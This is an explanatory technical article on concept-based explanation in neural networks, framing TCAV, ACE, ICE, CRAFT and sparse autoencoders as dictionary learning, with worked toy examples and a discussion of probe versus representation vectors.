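# Concept-Based Explanation as Dictionary Learning

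## Concepts as directions in a network's activations

Concept-based explanation is a family of methods for describing what a trained neural network computes in terms that a person can name, such as "stripes", "a car wheel" or "positive sentiment". It developed in the late 2010s, largely because researchers were dissatisfied with attribution methods, which highlight the pixels or words that most affected an output. Such a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard et al., 2022) gives the example of an image classifier that labels an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The heatmap does little to explain the mistake, but a concept-based analysis traces it to the concepts of dirt, which is common in photographs of shovels, and ski pants, which people wear when shoveling snow from a driveway.

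The methods differ a good deal, but nearly all assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in a layer's activation space.

### Activation vectors and single neurons

A neural network transforms its input in stages called layers. Each layer is made up of neurons, and for a given input each neuron outputs one number, its activation. A layer with d neurons therefore turns an image or a piece of text into a list of d numbers, called the activation vector. This vector is a point in d-dimensional space.

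The obvious way to read a vector of activations is one neuron at a time, which works for some neurons but not others. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle, and one that responds to dog heads in any pose. They also describe a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to excite it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it does not seem to track a subtle property that cats and cars share.

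Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they seem to be the norm in language models. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to explain the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older GPT-2 with GPT-4. The short explanations it wrote captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, under 2%. Some of the failures may be neurons with a single meaning that people find hard to put into words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, counts such meanings as concepts too.

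### Directions, and more of them than neurons

A direction in activation space is a weighted mixture of neurons, and a single neuron is the special case where all the weight is on that neuron. Well-known early evidence that directions can carry meaning came from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen". This arithmetic does not work consistently. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that one popular set of embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one.

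*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularised the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each feature (a property of the input that the network tracks) has its own direction w. If two features are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation vector is x₁w₁ + x₂w₂. Only this addition is linear; detecting a feature, such as a dog in a photograph, takes non-linear computation. The main theoretical reason to expect this structure is that each neuron in the next layer starts from a weighted sum of its inputs, so it needs only one step to pick out a feature that lies along a direction.

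The directions that represent concepts need not line up with individual neurons. Some layers favour alignment because they apply a non-linear function to each neuron separately. Word embeddings have no such step, so one could rotate the whole embedding space, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and get a model with the same outputs but different axes.

There may also be more directions than neurons. A space of d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. Elhage and colleagues call a network's use of these extra directions superposition, and they demonstrated it by training a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At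 80% sparsity, meaning that each feature was absent four times out of five, it represented four features as two opposed pairs. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Because the directions overlap, one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, an effect called interference. Rarely active features are seldom active together, so when features are sparse, the benefit of representing more of them can outweigh the interference.

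*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that if at most K of m features are active at once, on the order of K² log m neurons are enough to store all m and read each one back, within a small error, by a weighted sum. A layer can therefore store exponentially many features, because the number of neurons needed grows only logarithmically with m, though it grows much faster with K. A non-linear decoder would need only about K log(m/K) neurons. The paper proves that linear decoding cannot get close to that figure, because the number of neurons it needs grows almost as fast as K².

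So there is room for superposition, but whether large networks use it is an empirical question, and the direct evidence is narrower than the idea's popularity would suggest. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, examined the output layers of four families of open language models, treating each token (a word or word fragment) as a feature. Nearly all tokens had a vector of substantial length, and the average squared overlap between vectors fell roughly in proportion to one over the dimension, as expected for many nearly perpendicular vectors. This result was not guaranteed, because a network could have failed to represent its rare tokens. But it concerns only one layer, and tokens are a rather special set of features.

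Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a layer uses superposition. As *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, a layer of 10,000 neurons that represented only ten concepts would also look polysemantic if the ten directions were not aligned with individual neurons. A suitable rotation would then give each concept its own axis. This is impossible under superposition because there are more concepts than axes.

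Lee and colleagues distinguish two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The strong version, that networks represent all their features as directions, already has counterexamples, such as language models that represent the days of the week on a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is well supported but almost impossible to refute, since a defender can always reply that a failed case wasn't one of the features the claim covered. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. How the feature is defined can change the result. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers predicting whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours", from the viewpoint of the player to move, accuracy rose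 to 99%. The network had a direction for whose stone was on a square, but the first labels described the stone's colour.

### Finding a direction from labelled examples

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, gave the standard method for finding the direction of a concept chosen in advance. To find the direction for "striped", an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and records the activation vectors at one chosen layer. She then trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups of vectors apart. The classifier's boundary is a hyperplane in activation space, and the vector perpendicular to it is the concept activation vector, or CAV. If the classifier labels an activation a as striped whenever v·a + b > 0, then v is the CAV.

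The method leaves the network unchanged and works for concepts that are not among the network's own classes. Kim and colleagues ran some of their experiments with only 30 pictures from a search engine. One problem is that the method produces a CAV even for a random set of pictures. To guard against this, they repeat the training, typically 500 times, and reject concepts whose measured effect on the output is not consistent across the runs. Even a consistent CAV can reflect other things the examples have in common. When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a CAV for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest.

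A more basic limitation is that somebody has to think of the concept first. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) object that the space of possible concepts may be unlimited or unclear, that people may query the wrong ones, and that each query needs its own hand-labelled examples. In the classifier they studied, the most important concept for the class "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training images of the class that they checked. An analyst would have had to suspect that jerseys mattered before testing them with a CAV.

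Their alternative, Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), needs only a set of images from one class. It cuts each image into segments at several resolutions, runs every segment through the network, and groups the activation vectors into clusters. The clustering relies on an earlier finding that distance between activations in a classifier's late layers tracks how similar the images look to people. Each cluster is a candidate concept, and its centre is the concept's vector.

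### Atoms, codes and the matrix notation

Clustering puts each segment under exactly one concept, whereas most pictures contain several. Fel and colleagues, in CRAFT, instead write an activation vector as a sum. For images that a classifier labels "chain saw", their method returns six concepts, which they read as the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. Take a photograph of a saw propped against a tree. With invented numbers, its activation vector might be

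a ≈ 0.9 · engine + 0.7 · blade + 0.4 · trunk,

where each word stands for a vector with as many entries as the layer has neurons. Each of these vectors is an atom, and the six atoms together form the dictionary. The list of coefficients, here (0.9, 0.7, 0, 0, 0, 0.4), is the code. A code is sparse if few of its entries differ from zero. The sum only approximates the activation, and the squared distance between the two is the reconstruction error.

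Six atoms are far fewer than the neurons in such a layer. A dictionary is overcomplete when it has more atoms than the activation space has dimensions. It must be overcomplete to list all the concepts in a layer in superposition. Sparsity is then essential, because an overcomplete dictionary that spans the space can rebuild any activation exactly with infinitely many codes.

The n activation vectors from many inputs form the rows of an n × d matrix A. The dictionary D is an m × d matrix with one atom per row, and the codes form the rows of an n × m matrix Z, so A ≈ ZD. In a language model, each row of A usually represents one token. For image networks, Kim and colleagues flatten the layer's whole response to an image into one row, while CRAFT averages over the positions in an image crop to produce each row. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for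 CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, keep a separate row for each position in the image.

Later papers often call the atoms CAVs too, which blurs a useful distinction that Garg and colleagues draw between a feature's representation vector, which the network adds to the activation when the feature is present, and its probe vector, which is used to measure the feature's strength from the activation. An atom is a representation vector, while the normal of a classifier is closer to a probe vector. A feature's two vectors can point in different directions. Suppose the representation vectors for "cat" and "happy" are (1, 0) and (1, 1). A text with "cat" at strength 2 and "happy" at strength 3 then has the activation (5, 3). The probe vector that recovers the strength of "cat" is (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the "happy" vector and 45 degrees away from the "cat" vector.

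### From TCAV to sparse autoencoders

Kim and colleagues published their method, Testing with CAVs (TCAV), in 2018, and ACE followed in 2019. Zhang and colleagues' Invertible Concept-based Explanation (ICE), published in 2021, replaced the clustering with matrix factorisation. They preferred non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which allows no negative numbers in the atoms or the codes. Olah and others had already applied NMF to image networks in 2018. CRAFT, published in 2023, also used NMF and added a way to split a puzzling concept into sub-concepts at an earlier layer. The same year, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that the extraction steps of these methods are all cases of dictionary learning, a problem with roots in the sparse coding research of the 1990s. *Sparse Autoencoders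 Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the sparse autoencoder (SAE) to text models. An SAE is a small network whose encoder computes sparse codes and whose linear decoder is the dictionary, and it needs only unlabelled activations. In 2024 Anthropic reported an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and turning that feature up steered the model's text towards the bridge. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), who trained SAEs on the activations of large vision models, attribute the appeal of SAEs in *Archetypal SAE* to scale, since ordinary deep-learning tools can train them on very large datasets. However, *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) cites growing evidence that SAEs often do worse than simpler linear methods.

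In their 2023 unification, Fel and colleagues also separate two steps that TCAV, ACE, ICE and CRAFT share. Extraction produces the concept vectors, by hand-labelling or by factorising A. Importance scoring estimates how strongly each concept affects the network's output; TCAV, for instance, measures how the score for a class changes as the activation moves along the CAV. A well-extracted concept may not affect the output, because a layer can carry information that later layers do not use. For example, asphalt appears in almost every photograph of a police van, so ACE can form a coherent asphalt cluster from that class. When Ghorbani and colleagues scored the concepts, they found that the lettering "Police" was important to the classifier's output but the asphalt was not.

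## Writing each extraction method as the same factorisation problem

The case for treating ACE, ICE and CRAFT as dictionary learning comes down to one equation. In their 2023 unification, Fel and colleagues look for a small set of atoms whose weighted sums reproduce the activations, because a linear relation between concepts and activations is easier to interpret. The task is to

minimise ‖A − ZD‖² over Z and D,

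where ‖·‖² stands for the sum of the squares of all the entries. This is the total reconstruction error. Each method adds a constraint of its own:

- K-means, in ACE: each row of Z contains a single 1 and is zero elsewhere.
- Principal component analysis (PCA): the atoms have length one and are perpendicular to each other, so DDᵀ = I.
- NMF, in CRAFT and ICE: neither Z nor D contains a negative number.
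- Sparse autoencoders: Z = ψ(A), where ψ is a neural network, and each row of Z has at most K non-zero entries.

The constraints on Z and D largely determine which concepts a method extracts. For any invertible m × m matrix M, the codes ZM and the dictionary M⁻¹D have the same product as Z and D, so they reconstruct the activations equally well from different atoms. Without a constraint, a dictionary of recognisable concepts therefore fits the activations no better than a scrambled version of it.

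To illustrate the differences, suppose a layer has two neurons and three images produce the activations (3, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3). The first image shows a wheel, the second a window, and the third both.

### K-means

If row i of Z has its 1 in position j, the reconstruction of activation i is atom j, and the error is the squared distance between the two. Summing these errors over all activations gives the K-means objective. The standard algorithm alternates between assigning each activation to its nearest atom and moving each atom to the mean of the activations assigned to it.

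With two atoms for three images, two of the images must share an atom. Pairing the window image with the one that shows both objects puts their atom halfway between them, at (1.5, 3), and gives an error of 4.5. Pairing the wheel image with the one that shows both also gives an error of 4.5, while pairing wheel with window gives 9. The two best solutions are therefore equally good, and neither can represent the third image as containing both a wheel and a window. As an advantage of the method, Fel and colleagues note that every reconstruction is an average of real activations and so stays close to the data.

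The equation describes only the clustering step of ACE, though. Ghorbani and colleagues cut each of 50 images into 15, 50 and 80 segments, which makes roughly 7,250 segments per class. They ran K-means with 25 clusters, kept the 40 segments nearest to each centre, and then dropped clusters that came from too few images or had too few members. At most 1,000 segments remain, so most rows of A end up with no code. Zhang and colleagues objected that it is hard to tell how much information such an explanation has lost. TCAV computes ACE's importance scores from the remaining segments and doesn't use the centroids.

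### PCA

When the atoms are perpendicular and have length one, the best coefficient for each atom is its inner product with the activation, so z = aDᵀ. The remaining error is ‖a‖² − ‖aDᵀ‖². Minimising it over the whole dataset means choosing the m directions that capture the most squared length, which are the leading eigenvectors of AᵀA.

By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, no other product of n × m codes and m atoms has a smaller error, even if its atoms are not perpendicular. The perpendicularity constraint therefore does not increase the minimum error. We can replace any dictionary that has no more atoms than dimensions with a perpendicular basis for the same space, and adjust the codes so that every reconstruction stays the same.

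For the three images, AᵀA has the rows (18, 9) and (9, 18). Its eigenvectors point along (1, 1), with eigenvalue 27, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 9. Using both as atoms gives zero error, but the codes are hard to interpret. The first atom means something like "wheel and window together" and the second "wheel rather than window". The window image then contains a negative amount of the second atom.

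Perpendicularity alone doesn't determine these atoms, because the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are also perpendicular and give zero error. PCA gives (1, 1) and (1, −1) because it takes directions in order of how much of the data they capture, a convention the equation doesn't include.

The equation also has no term for the mean, whereas ordinary PCA subtracts the mean activation first. Here the mean is (2, 2), and subtracting it reverses the order of the atoms, so (1, −1) now captures 9 units of squared length and (1, 1) only 3. Fel and colleagues criticise PCA partly because it can overlook a concept present in every image of a class, such as a dog's head in pictures of dogs, since that concept adds nothing to the variance. This is true when the mean is subtracted, but without that step, a concept that is always present adds a great deal to AᵀA and tends to dominate the first atom.

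### NMF

NMF replaces the perpendicularity constraint with a non-negativity constraint, so an atom can add to the reconstruction but not cancel part of it. In CRAFT, Fel and colleagues apply NMF to layers whose activations are never negative, as in any layer that ends in a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero). Once D is fixed, the code for a new image is the z ≥ 0 that minimises ‖a − zD‖², which is a non-negative least-squares problem. Coefficients that ordinary least squares would make negative often end up at exactly zero, so NMF codes tend to be fairly sparse even though the constraint doesn't limit the number of non-zero entries.

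In the example, a sum of non-negative atoms can equal (3, 0) only if every atom in the sum has a zero in second place, and (0, 3) only if every atom has a zero in first place. So the two atoms must lie along the axes, the third image has the code (3, 3), and the error is zero. Most people would want this answer, with one atom for wheels, one for windows, and both present in the third image.

The example suits NMF because it includes one image of each thing on its own. In general, the non-negativity constraint allows atoms to represent parts but does not guarantee that they will. This makes it unsafe to rely on the popular view, shared by Fel and colleagues, that NMF inherently encourages a representation by parts. In *On the Equivalence of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization and K-means*, Ding, He and colleagues (2005) ran NMF with 16 atoms on photographs of faces and on handwritten digits,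 and many of the atoms looked like whole faces or whole digits rather than noses or pen strokes.

When A has no negative entries, the shared form lets us order uncentred PCA, NMF and K-means by their lowest possible error for the same number of atoms. The averages of A's rows also have no negative entries, so every K-means solution satisfies the NMF constraint. Every NMF solution is a matrix whose rank is at most the number of atoms, and by the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, uncentred PCA achieves the lowest error of any such matrix. The lowest possible error of uncentred PCA is therefore at most that of NMF, which is at most that of K-means. The errors that Fel and colleagues measured on three image classifiers followed this order.

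### Sparse autoencoders

With the first three methods, the code is whatever minimises the error for the given atoms. In an SAE, an encoder computes the code, usually with a single layer z = σ(aW + b), where σ is a non-linear function. A common choice for σ is TopK, which keeps the K largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero.

The older methods also have encoders. The nearest atom to a is the one with the largest value of a·dⱼ − ½‖dⱼ‖², so K-means applies a linear layer, then sets the largest output to 1 and the others to 0. PCA uses only a linear layer. For NMF, one can start from z = 0, take a gradient step of size η, and set negative entries to zero. This gives z = max(0, ηaDᵀ), which is a ReLU layer, and repeating the step adds more layers. Fel and colleagues make the same comparison in *Archetypal SAE* and note that decoding is linear in every case.

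How much the condition Z = ψ(A) restricts the codes depends on the network ψ. A large enough ψ can map each distinct activation to any code, so the condition rules out almost nothing and the limit K is the main constraint. A single-layer ψ is more restrictive, because it may be unable to compute the code that best rebuilds an activation.

The toy example can be factorised with three atoms of length one, along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with only one active at a time. An encoder that takes inner products and keeps the largest then reconstructs all three images perfectly, because the third atom represents "wheel and window" as a separate concept.

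| Method | Atoms | Codes for (3, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means, two atoms (one of two solutions) | (3, 0), (1.5, 3) | (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) | 4.5 |
| Uncentred PCA, two atoms | (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) | (2.1, 2.1), (2.1, −2.1), (4.2, 0) | 0 |
| NMF, two atoms | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (3, 0), (0, 3), (3, 3) | 0 |
| SAE, three atoms, K = 1 | (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.71, 0.71) | (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0), (0, 0, 4.2) | 0 |

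Three of the four rows have no reconstruction error but differ in which atoms the images share, so reconstruction error can't determine which description of the images is right. In the PCA solution, all three images share an atom. In the NMF solution, the third image shares one atom with each of the others. In the SAE solution, no two images share an atom.

The SAE was also the least developed entry in the 2023 list. The "sparse autoencoder" that Fel and colleagues trained had a three-layer encoder, ten codes and no limit on how many could be active. They showed it in one illustration and measured only PCA, K-means and NMF. SAEs have since become much larger (the 2025 team trained one with 32,000 atoms on a vision model), but not all of them satisfy the constraint as written. The original kind has no fixed K. Training penalises large codes, and the analyst adjusts the penalty until the codes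 are sparse enough.

### Where ICE belongs, and how NMF relates to K-means

The literature classifies ICE inconsistently. The 2023 paper lists it under NMF but also cites it as a source for PCA. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues reprint the list with ICE under PCA and only CRAFT under NMF. The same team's blog post, *Archetypal SAEs* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), prints the list again but does not mention ICE beside PCA. ICE belongs under NMF, since Zhang and colleagues use PCA and K-means only as baselines in the original ICE paper. PCA matched the network's predictions slightly better, but they chose NMF for its balance of accuracy and interpretability.

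Zhang and colleagues also deserve some credit for the unification. Two years before it, they had pointed out in the ICE paper that clustering is a matrix factorisation in which each code has a single non-zero entry.

Fel and colleagues also make a mathematical slip in the 2023 paper. They describe NMF as a relaxed version of K-means and say that requiring the dictionary to be orthogonal would turn it back into K-means. Ding and colleagues prove a result of this kind, but they require the codes to be orthogonal instead.

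In NMF, the inner product of two columns of Z is a sum of nonnegative products, one per activation. If the columns are orthogonal, this sum is zero, so every product must be zero and no activation can use both atoms. Orthogonal codes therefore leave each activation with at most one atom, which is clustering. If the rows of D are orthogonal instead, the same argument shows that no neuron can belong to two atoms. This sorts the neurons into groups, but an activation can still mix any number of atoms. The three-point example shows the difference, since the NMF atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) are already orthogonal and the error is zero, whereas the K-means error is at least 4.5. Ding and colleagues show that when both factors are orthogonal, the problem becomes clustering the rows and columns of the matrix at the same time.

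Even orthogonal codes don't give K-means exactly, because the one non-zero coefficient can be any size, while in K-means it is always 1. Ding and colleagues fix the coefficient at 1 by rescaling the data and requiring each row of codes to sum to one. *Two algorithms for orthogonal nonnegative matrix factorization with application to clustering* (Pompili, Gillis and colleagues, 2014) shows that without that step, the problem becomes a weighted form of spherical K-means, which groups points by direction instead of distance. In the example, the window image and the image with both things can now share an atom along (0.53, 0.85), with coefficients of about 2.6 and 4.1, and the total error falls from 4.5 to 3.4.

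If a network represents a concept as a direction, a strong instance of the concept lies farther along that direction than a weak one. K-means may put the two in separate clusters, but a method that groups by direction would keep them together. Pompili and colleagues give the similar example of a long and a short document on the same topic, whose word-count vectors are roughly multiples of each other.

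### Methods that fit the template loosely

The word "sparse" is too strong in "concept extraction is sparse dictionary learning", a common summary of the 2023 argument, because PCA codes are dense, with almost every atom getting a non-zero coefficient for almost every input. When Fel and colleagues compared SAEs with older methods in *Archetypal SAE*, they set aside all three classical methods on their own list because PCA isn't sparse, K-means has fixed sparsity, and NMF needs non-negative activations, which many modern networks don't have.

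They instead used two variants from *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008). Semi-NMF keeps the codes non-negative but lets the atoms have any sign. In the toy example, the atoms (1, −1) and (0, 1) can then reconstruct the data perfectly with non-negative codes, so the wheel and window atoms are no longer the only solution. Convex-NMF requires each atom to be a weighted average of the data points, with non-negative weights. This forces the atoms in the example back to (3, 0) and (0, 3). Archetypal dictionaries later applied a similar restriction to SAEs.

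Overcompleteness, which means having more atoms than dimensions, is another poor fit. PCA can't be overcomplete because there are only as many perpendicular directions as dimensions, and CRAFT uses far fewer atoms than dimensions by design. Fel and colleagues reply in a footnote that the result is typically overcomplete when the dictionaries for all classes are combined. Their arithmetic is right, since Zhang and colleagues fitted between 5 and 50 atoms for each of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Combining these would give 5,000 to 50,000 atoms in a layer of 2,048 dimensions.

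But pooling separate dictionaries differs from fitting one overcomplete dictionary. The code for a rabbit image uses only the rabbit atoms, because the image's class determines which atoms are available before fitting begins. This avoids the hard part of sparse coding, which is finding the few atoms out of 50,000 that the image contains. The pool may also hold hundreds of near-copies of "grass", one for each outdoor class.

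Some concept-based methods don't fit this formulation, although the 2023 paper describes it as covering all known ones. Kim and colleagues' CAVs, for example, are not trained to reconstruct activations.

### Whether the shared form is trivial

One could object that this unification is too easy. Factor analysis, independent component analysis and almost any other linear model with hidden variables can also be written as A ≈ ZD plus some condition. The methods share the reconstruction error, but the invertible matrix M shows that different dictionaries can give the same error. The constraints that separate a useful dictionary from a scrambled one differ between methods, so on this view calling them all dictionary learning is about as informative as calling them all optimisation.

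This seems correct as a point about explanation. The template gives no reason to expect that atoms will match human concepts, and it doesn't determine which constraint suits which network. Its defenders can fairly answer that it was meant only to make the methods comparable.

Once every method returns a Z and a D, the same formulas can score all of them. Fel and colleagues use five measures: the relative reconstruction error, the sparsity of the codes, the stability of the atoms when refitted on other subsets of the data, the distance between the distributions of real and rebuilt activations, and the distance from each rebuilt activation to the nearest real one. If we feed ZD into the rest of the network and treat the codes as inputs, attribution methods designed for pixels can also measure the importance of concepts. They derived seven new importance scores this way.

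The shared formulation also makes claims about the methods easier to criticise. The claim about orthogonal dictionaries and K-means was precise enough to refute with three points, but a claim that one method finds "more meaningful concepts" than another is much harder to test.

### Dictionaries for images with captions

Building new methods with the template is a better test of it. *SCoCCA* (Gordon, Levi and Gilboa, 2026) explicitly adopts the 2023 framework and extends it to CLIP, a model that places images and captions in the same vector space. Image and text vectors still occupy separate regions of that space, a mismatch called the modality gap. A dictionary fitted only to image vectors does not use the captions.

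Their solution is canonical correlation analysis, a statistical technique from the 1930s. It finds pairs of projections, one for images and one for texts, whose outputs correlate as strongly as possible across matching image-text pairs. If the columns of U are the image projections and Σ is the covariance matrix of the image vectors, the atoms are the columns of ΣU. Multiplying by Σ turns the projections, which are probe vectors, into representation vectors. This fits the template, with the centred image vectors as A and Z = AU as the codes. The columns of Z are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the dictionary that minimises ‖A − ZD‖² is UᵀΣ, whose rows are the same atoms.

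For a new image, Gordon and colleagues compute a sparser code with the Lasso, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. They name the atoms by matching them one-to-one with classes, so that each atom lies as close as possible to the average image vector of its class. SCoCCA has the form A ≈ ZD but does not solve the 2023 problem as stated, because it chooses the atoms by their correlation with the captions and minimises reconstruction error only afterwards.

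On 500 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, SCoCCA's relative reconstruction error was 0.04, compared with 0.15 for Varimax (a method based on rotating principal components), 0.29 for K-means and 0.43 for NMF. Moving the coefficient of one class's atom to another's in the SCoCCA codes raised a classifier's probability for the new class by 0.95 on average, compared with 0.75 for Varimax and 0.10 for labelled CAVs. Labelled CAVs did better at deletion, where removing a class's CAV lowered the probability of that class by 0.93, compared with 0.87 for SCoCCA.

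CLIP vectors contain negative entries, so the poor result for NMF probably reflects the mismatch between the data and the constraint more than a weakness of NMF in general. The atoms stand for ImageNet classes, and a classifier of the same classes judges the edits, which is an easier test than finding concepts nobody had listed. The codes are also only loosely sparse, since accuracy was best when about half of the coefficients were zero. Despite these limits, the table of results compares labelled vectors, clusters, factorisations and a caption-based dictionary on the same measures, which is the kind of comparison the template was meant to allow.

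### Dictionaries for several models

The matrix form can also describe several networks at once, in two ways. Suppose A₁ and A₂ hold the activations of two networks for the same inputs. Placing them side by side gives [A₁ A₂] ≈ Z[D₁ D₂], where each input has one code shared by both networks and each network has its own atoms. Stacking them vertically gives a single dictionary for both networks, with separate codes. Stacking requires the two layers to have the same width or be mapped to the same width.

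Universal Sparse Autoencoders (USAE), a 2025 method co-developed by Fel, is close to the side-by-side version. At each training step, one network's encoder computes the code, and a separate decoder for each network reconstructs that network's activations from it. SPARC, published in 2026, strengthens the link by requiring the same positions of the code to be active for all the networks. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) argues that such methods align only the numbering of the concepts. Atom 12 may stand for clouds in both networks, but each network has a different vector for it, which is no use in the other network.

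Their own method is nearer to the vertical version. A fixed random projection brings all activations to a common width, and one TopK encoder serves every network. The model for network i is

Aᵢ ≈ Zᵢˢʰ Dˢʰ + Zᵢᵖʳ Dᵢᵖʳ,

with a shared dictionary Dˢʰ and a private dictionary Dᵢᵖʳ for whatever is peculiar to that network. A learned gate, with a value between 0 and 1 for each position in the code, splits the coefficient between the two. Training rewards the shared part for rebuilding the activations on its own, since the private dictionaries could otherwise absorb everything. It also rewards different networks for activating the same shared atoms on the same input.

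Zhu and Luo tested this on three vision models, ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2. The full model explained about 60% of the variance in their activations, and the shared dictionary alone about 54%. A separate SAE for each network explained 71%, so sharing a dictionary reduces accuracy somewhat. When they rebuilt one network's activations from another network's codes, USAE reached 20% and SPARC 41%, though they caution that these figures are only roughly comparable to their own.

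They then froze the shared dictionary and applied it to CLIP, which they had not used in training. With a newly trained linear input layer and a new private dictionary, the model explained 83% of the variance, of which the shared atoms alone accounted for 48%. The shared atoms carry over to some extent, but the input layer was trained to make them fit CLIP, and much of the accuracy depended on atoms trained specifically for CLIP.

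## Choosing between labelled concept vectors and a learned dictionary

Kim and colleagues' labelled CAVs are the best-known concept vectors that the template A ≈ ZD leaves out, and the reason lies in what their training minimises. Let t be a column of labels, with a 1 for every input that shows the concept and a 0 for every other input. One common way to fit a CAV is ridge regression, which looks for the vector v and the offset b that minimise

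‖t − Av − b‖² + λ‖v‖².

The regression predicts the labels from the activations, whereas dictionary learning reconstructs the activations from the codes, using atoms as the components. A CAV can therefore detect a concept by giving the two groups of examples different scores, even if it doesn't resemble anything in A.

As the example of "cat" and "happy" showed, the two can point in different directions.

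### Filters and patterns

The standard account of the difference comes from brain imaging, where researchers often train a classifier on recordings and then read its weights as a map of where a mental process takes place. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show why that can go wrong. Suppose two sensors record

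x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n,

where s is the signal of interest and n is a distractor, such as the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first gives exactly s, so the best detector is (1, −1). It puts as much weight on the second sensor as on the first, although the second sensor contains no trace of s. The signal enters the data along (1, 0). Haufe and colleagues call (1, −1) the filter and (1, 0) the pattern, and they warn that a surgeon who used filter weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

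Filters and patterns are other names for probe and representation vectors, respectively. The atoms here, (1, 0) and (1, 1), are the same as in the "cat" and "happy" example. The filters are the columns of D⁻¹, so each filter depends on every atom in the dictionary. If the second sensor recorded 2n instead of n, the pattern of s would still be (1, 0), but its filter would change to (1, −½). *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) states that the distractor largely determines the direction of a linear model's weights.

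A filter can even put most of its weight on an uninformative channel. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, two classes differ only in their average on x₁, but channels x₁ and x₂ have correlated noise. On its own, x₁ has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, and x₂ has 0.04. The optimal classifier gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁ and reaches a correlation of 0.92.

The pattern of a filter v is Σv divided by the variance of the filter's output, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. In the first example, if s has variance 1, n has variance 4, and the two are uncorrelated, then Σ has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 4), and multiplying it by the filter (1, −1) gives (1, 0). Gordon and colleagues' caption-based dictionary also uses this multiplication by Σ.

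The distinction matters when someone uses a CAV for more than detection. Suppose an analyst wants to strengthen s and adds the filter to the activation. Since (1, −1) = 2·(1, 0) − (1, 1), the edit adds two units of s but also removes one unit of n. Or suppose the network's output equals x₂, so s has no effect on it. A TCAV-style test along the pattern (1, 0) correctly shows no change. The same test along the filter (1, −1) shows the output falling, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that s counts against the class.

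### Fitting a pattern from labels

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, apply this to CAVs. Instead of predicting the labels from the activations, they predict the activations from the labels, which means finding the vector h and the offset b that minimise

‖A − thᵀ − 1bᵀ‖²,

where 1 is a column of ones. This is the factorisation problem again, with a single atom h, an offset, and codes that a person has supplied. So the usual CAV doesn't belong in the dictionary framework, but a close relative does. The solution is the covariance between activations and labels divided by the variance of the labels. For labels of 0 and 1, it is just the mean activation of the positive examples minus the mean activation of the negative ones.

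The pattern also responds more sensibly than the filter to a change of units. If we multiply one neuron's activations by 1,000, a classifier needs only a thousandth of the weight on that neuron, so the filter points less along that neuron's axis. The pattern's entry for the neuron is multiplied by 1,000, just as the data is.

To compare the two kinds of vector, Pahde and colleagues built datasets in which they controlled the concept. For example, they added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-lesion collection and brightened some of the hand X-rays in another. They ran the same image through the network with and without the timestamp and took the change in activation as the true concept direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG16, patterns were closer to this direction than filters were, while filters were better at separating images with the concept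 from those without it.

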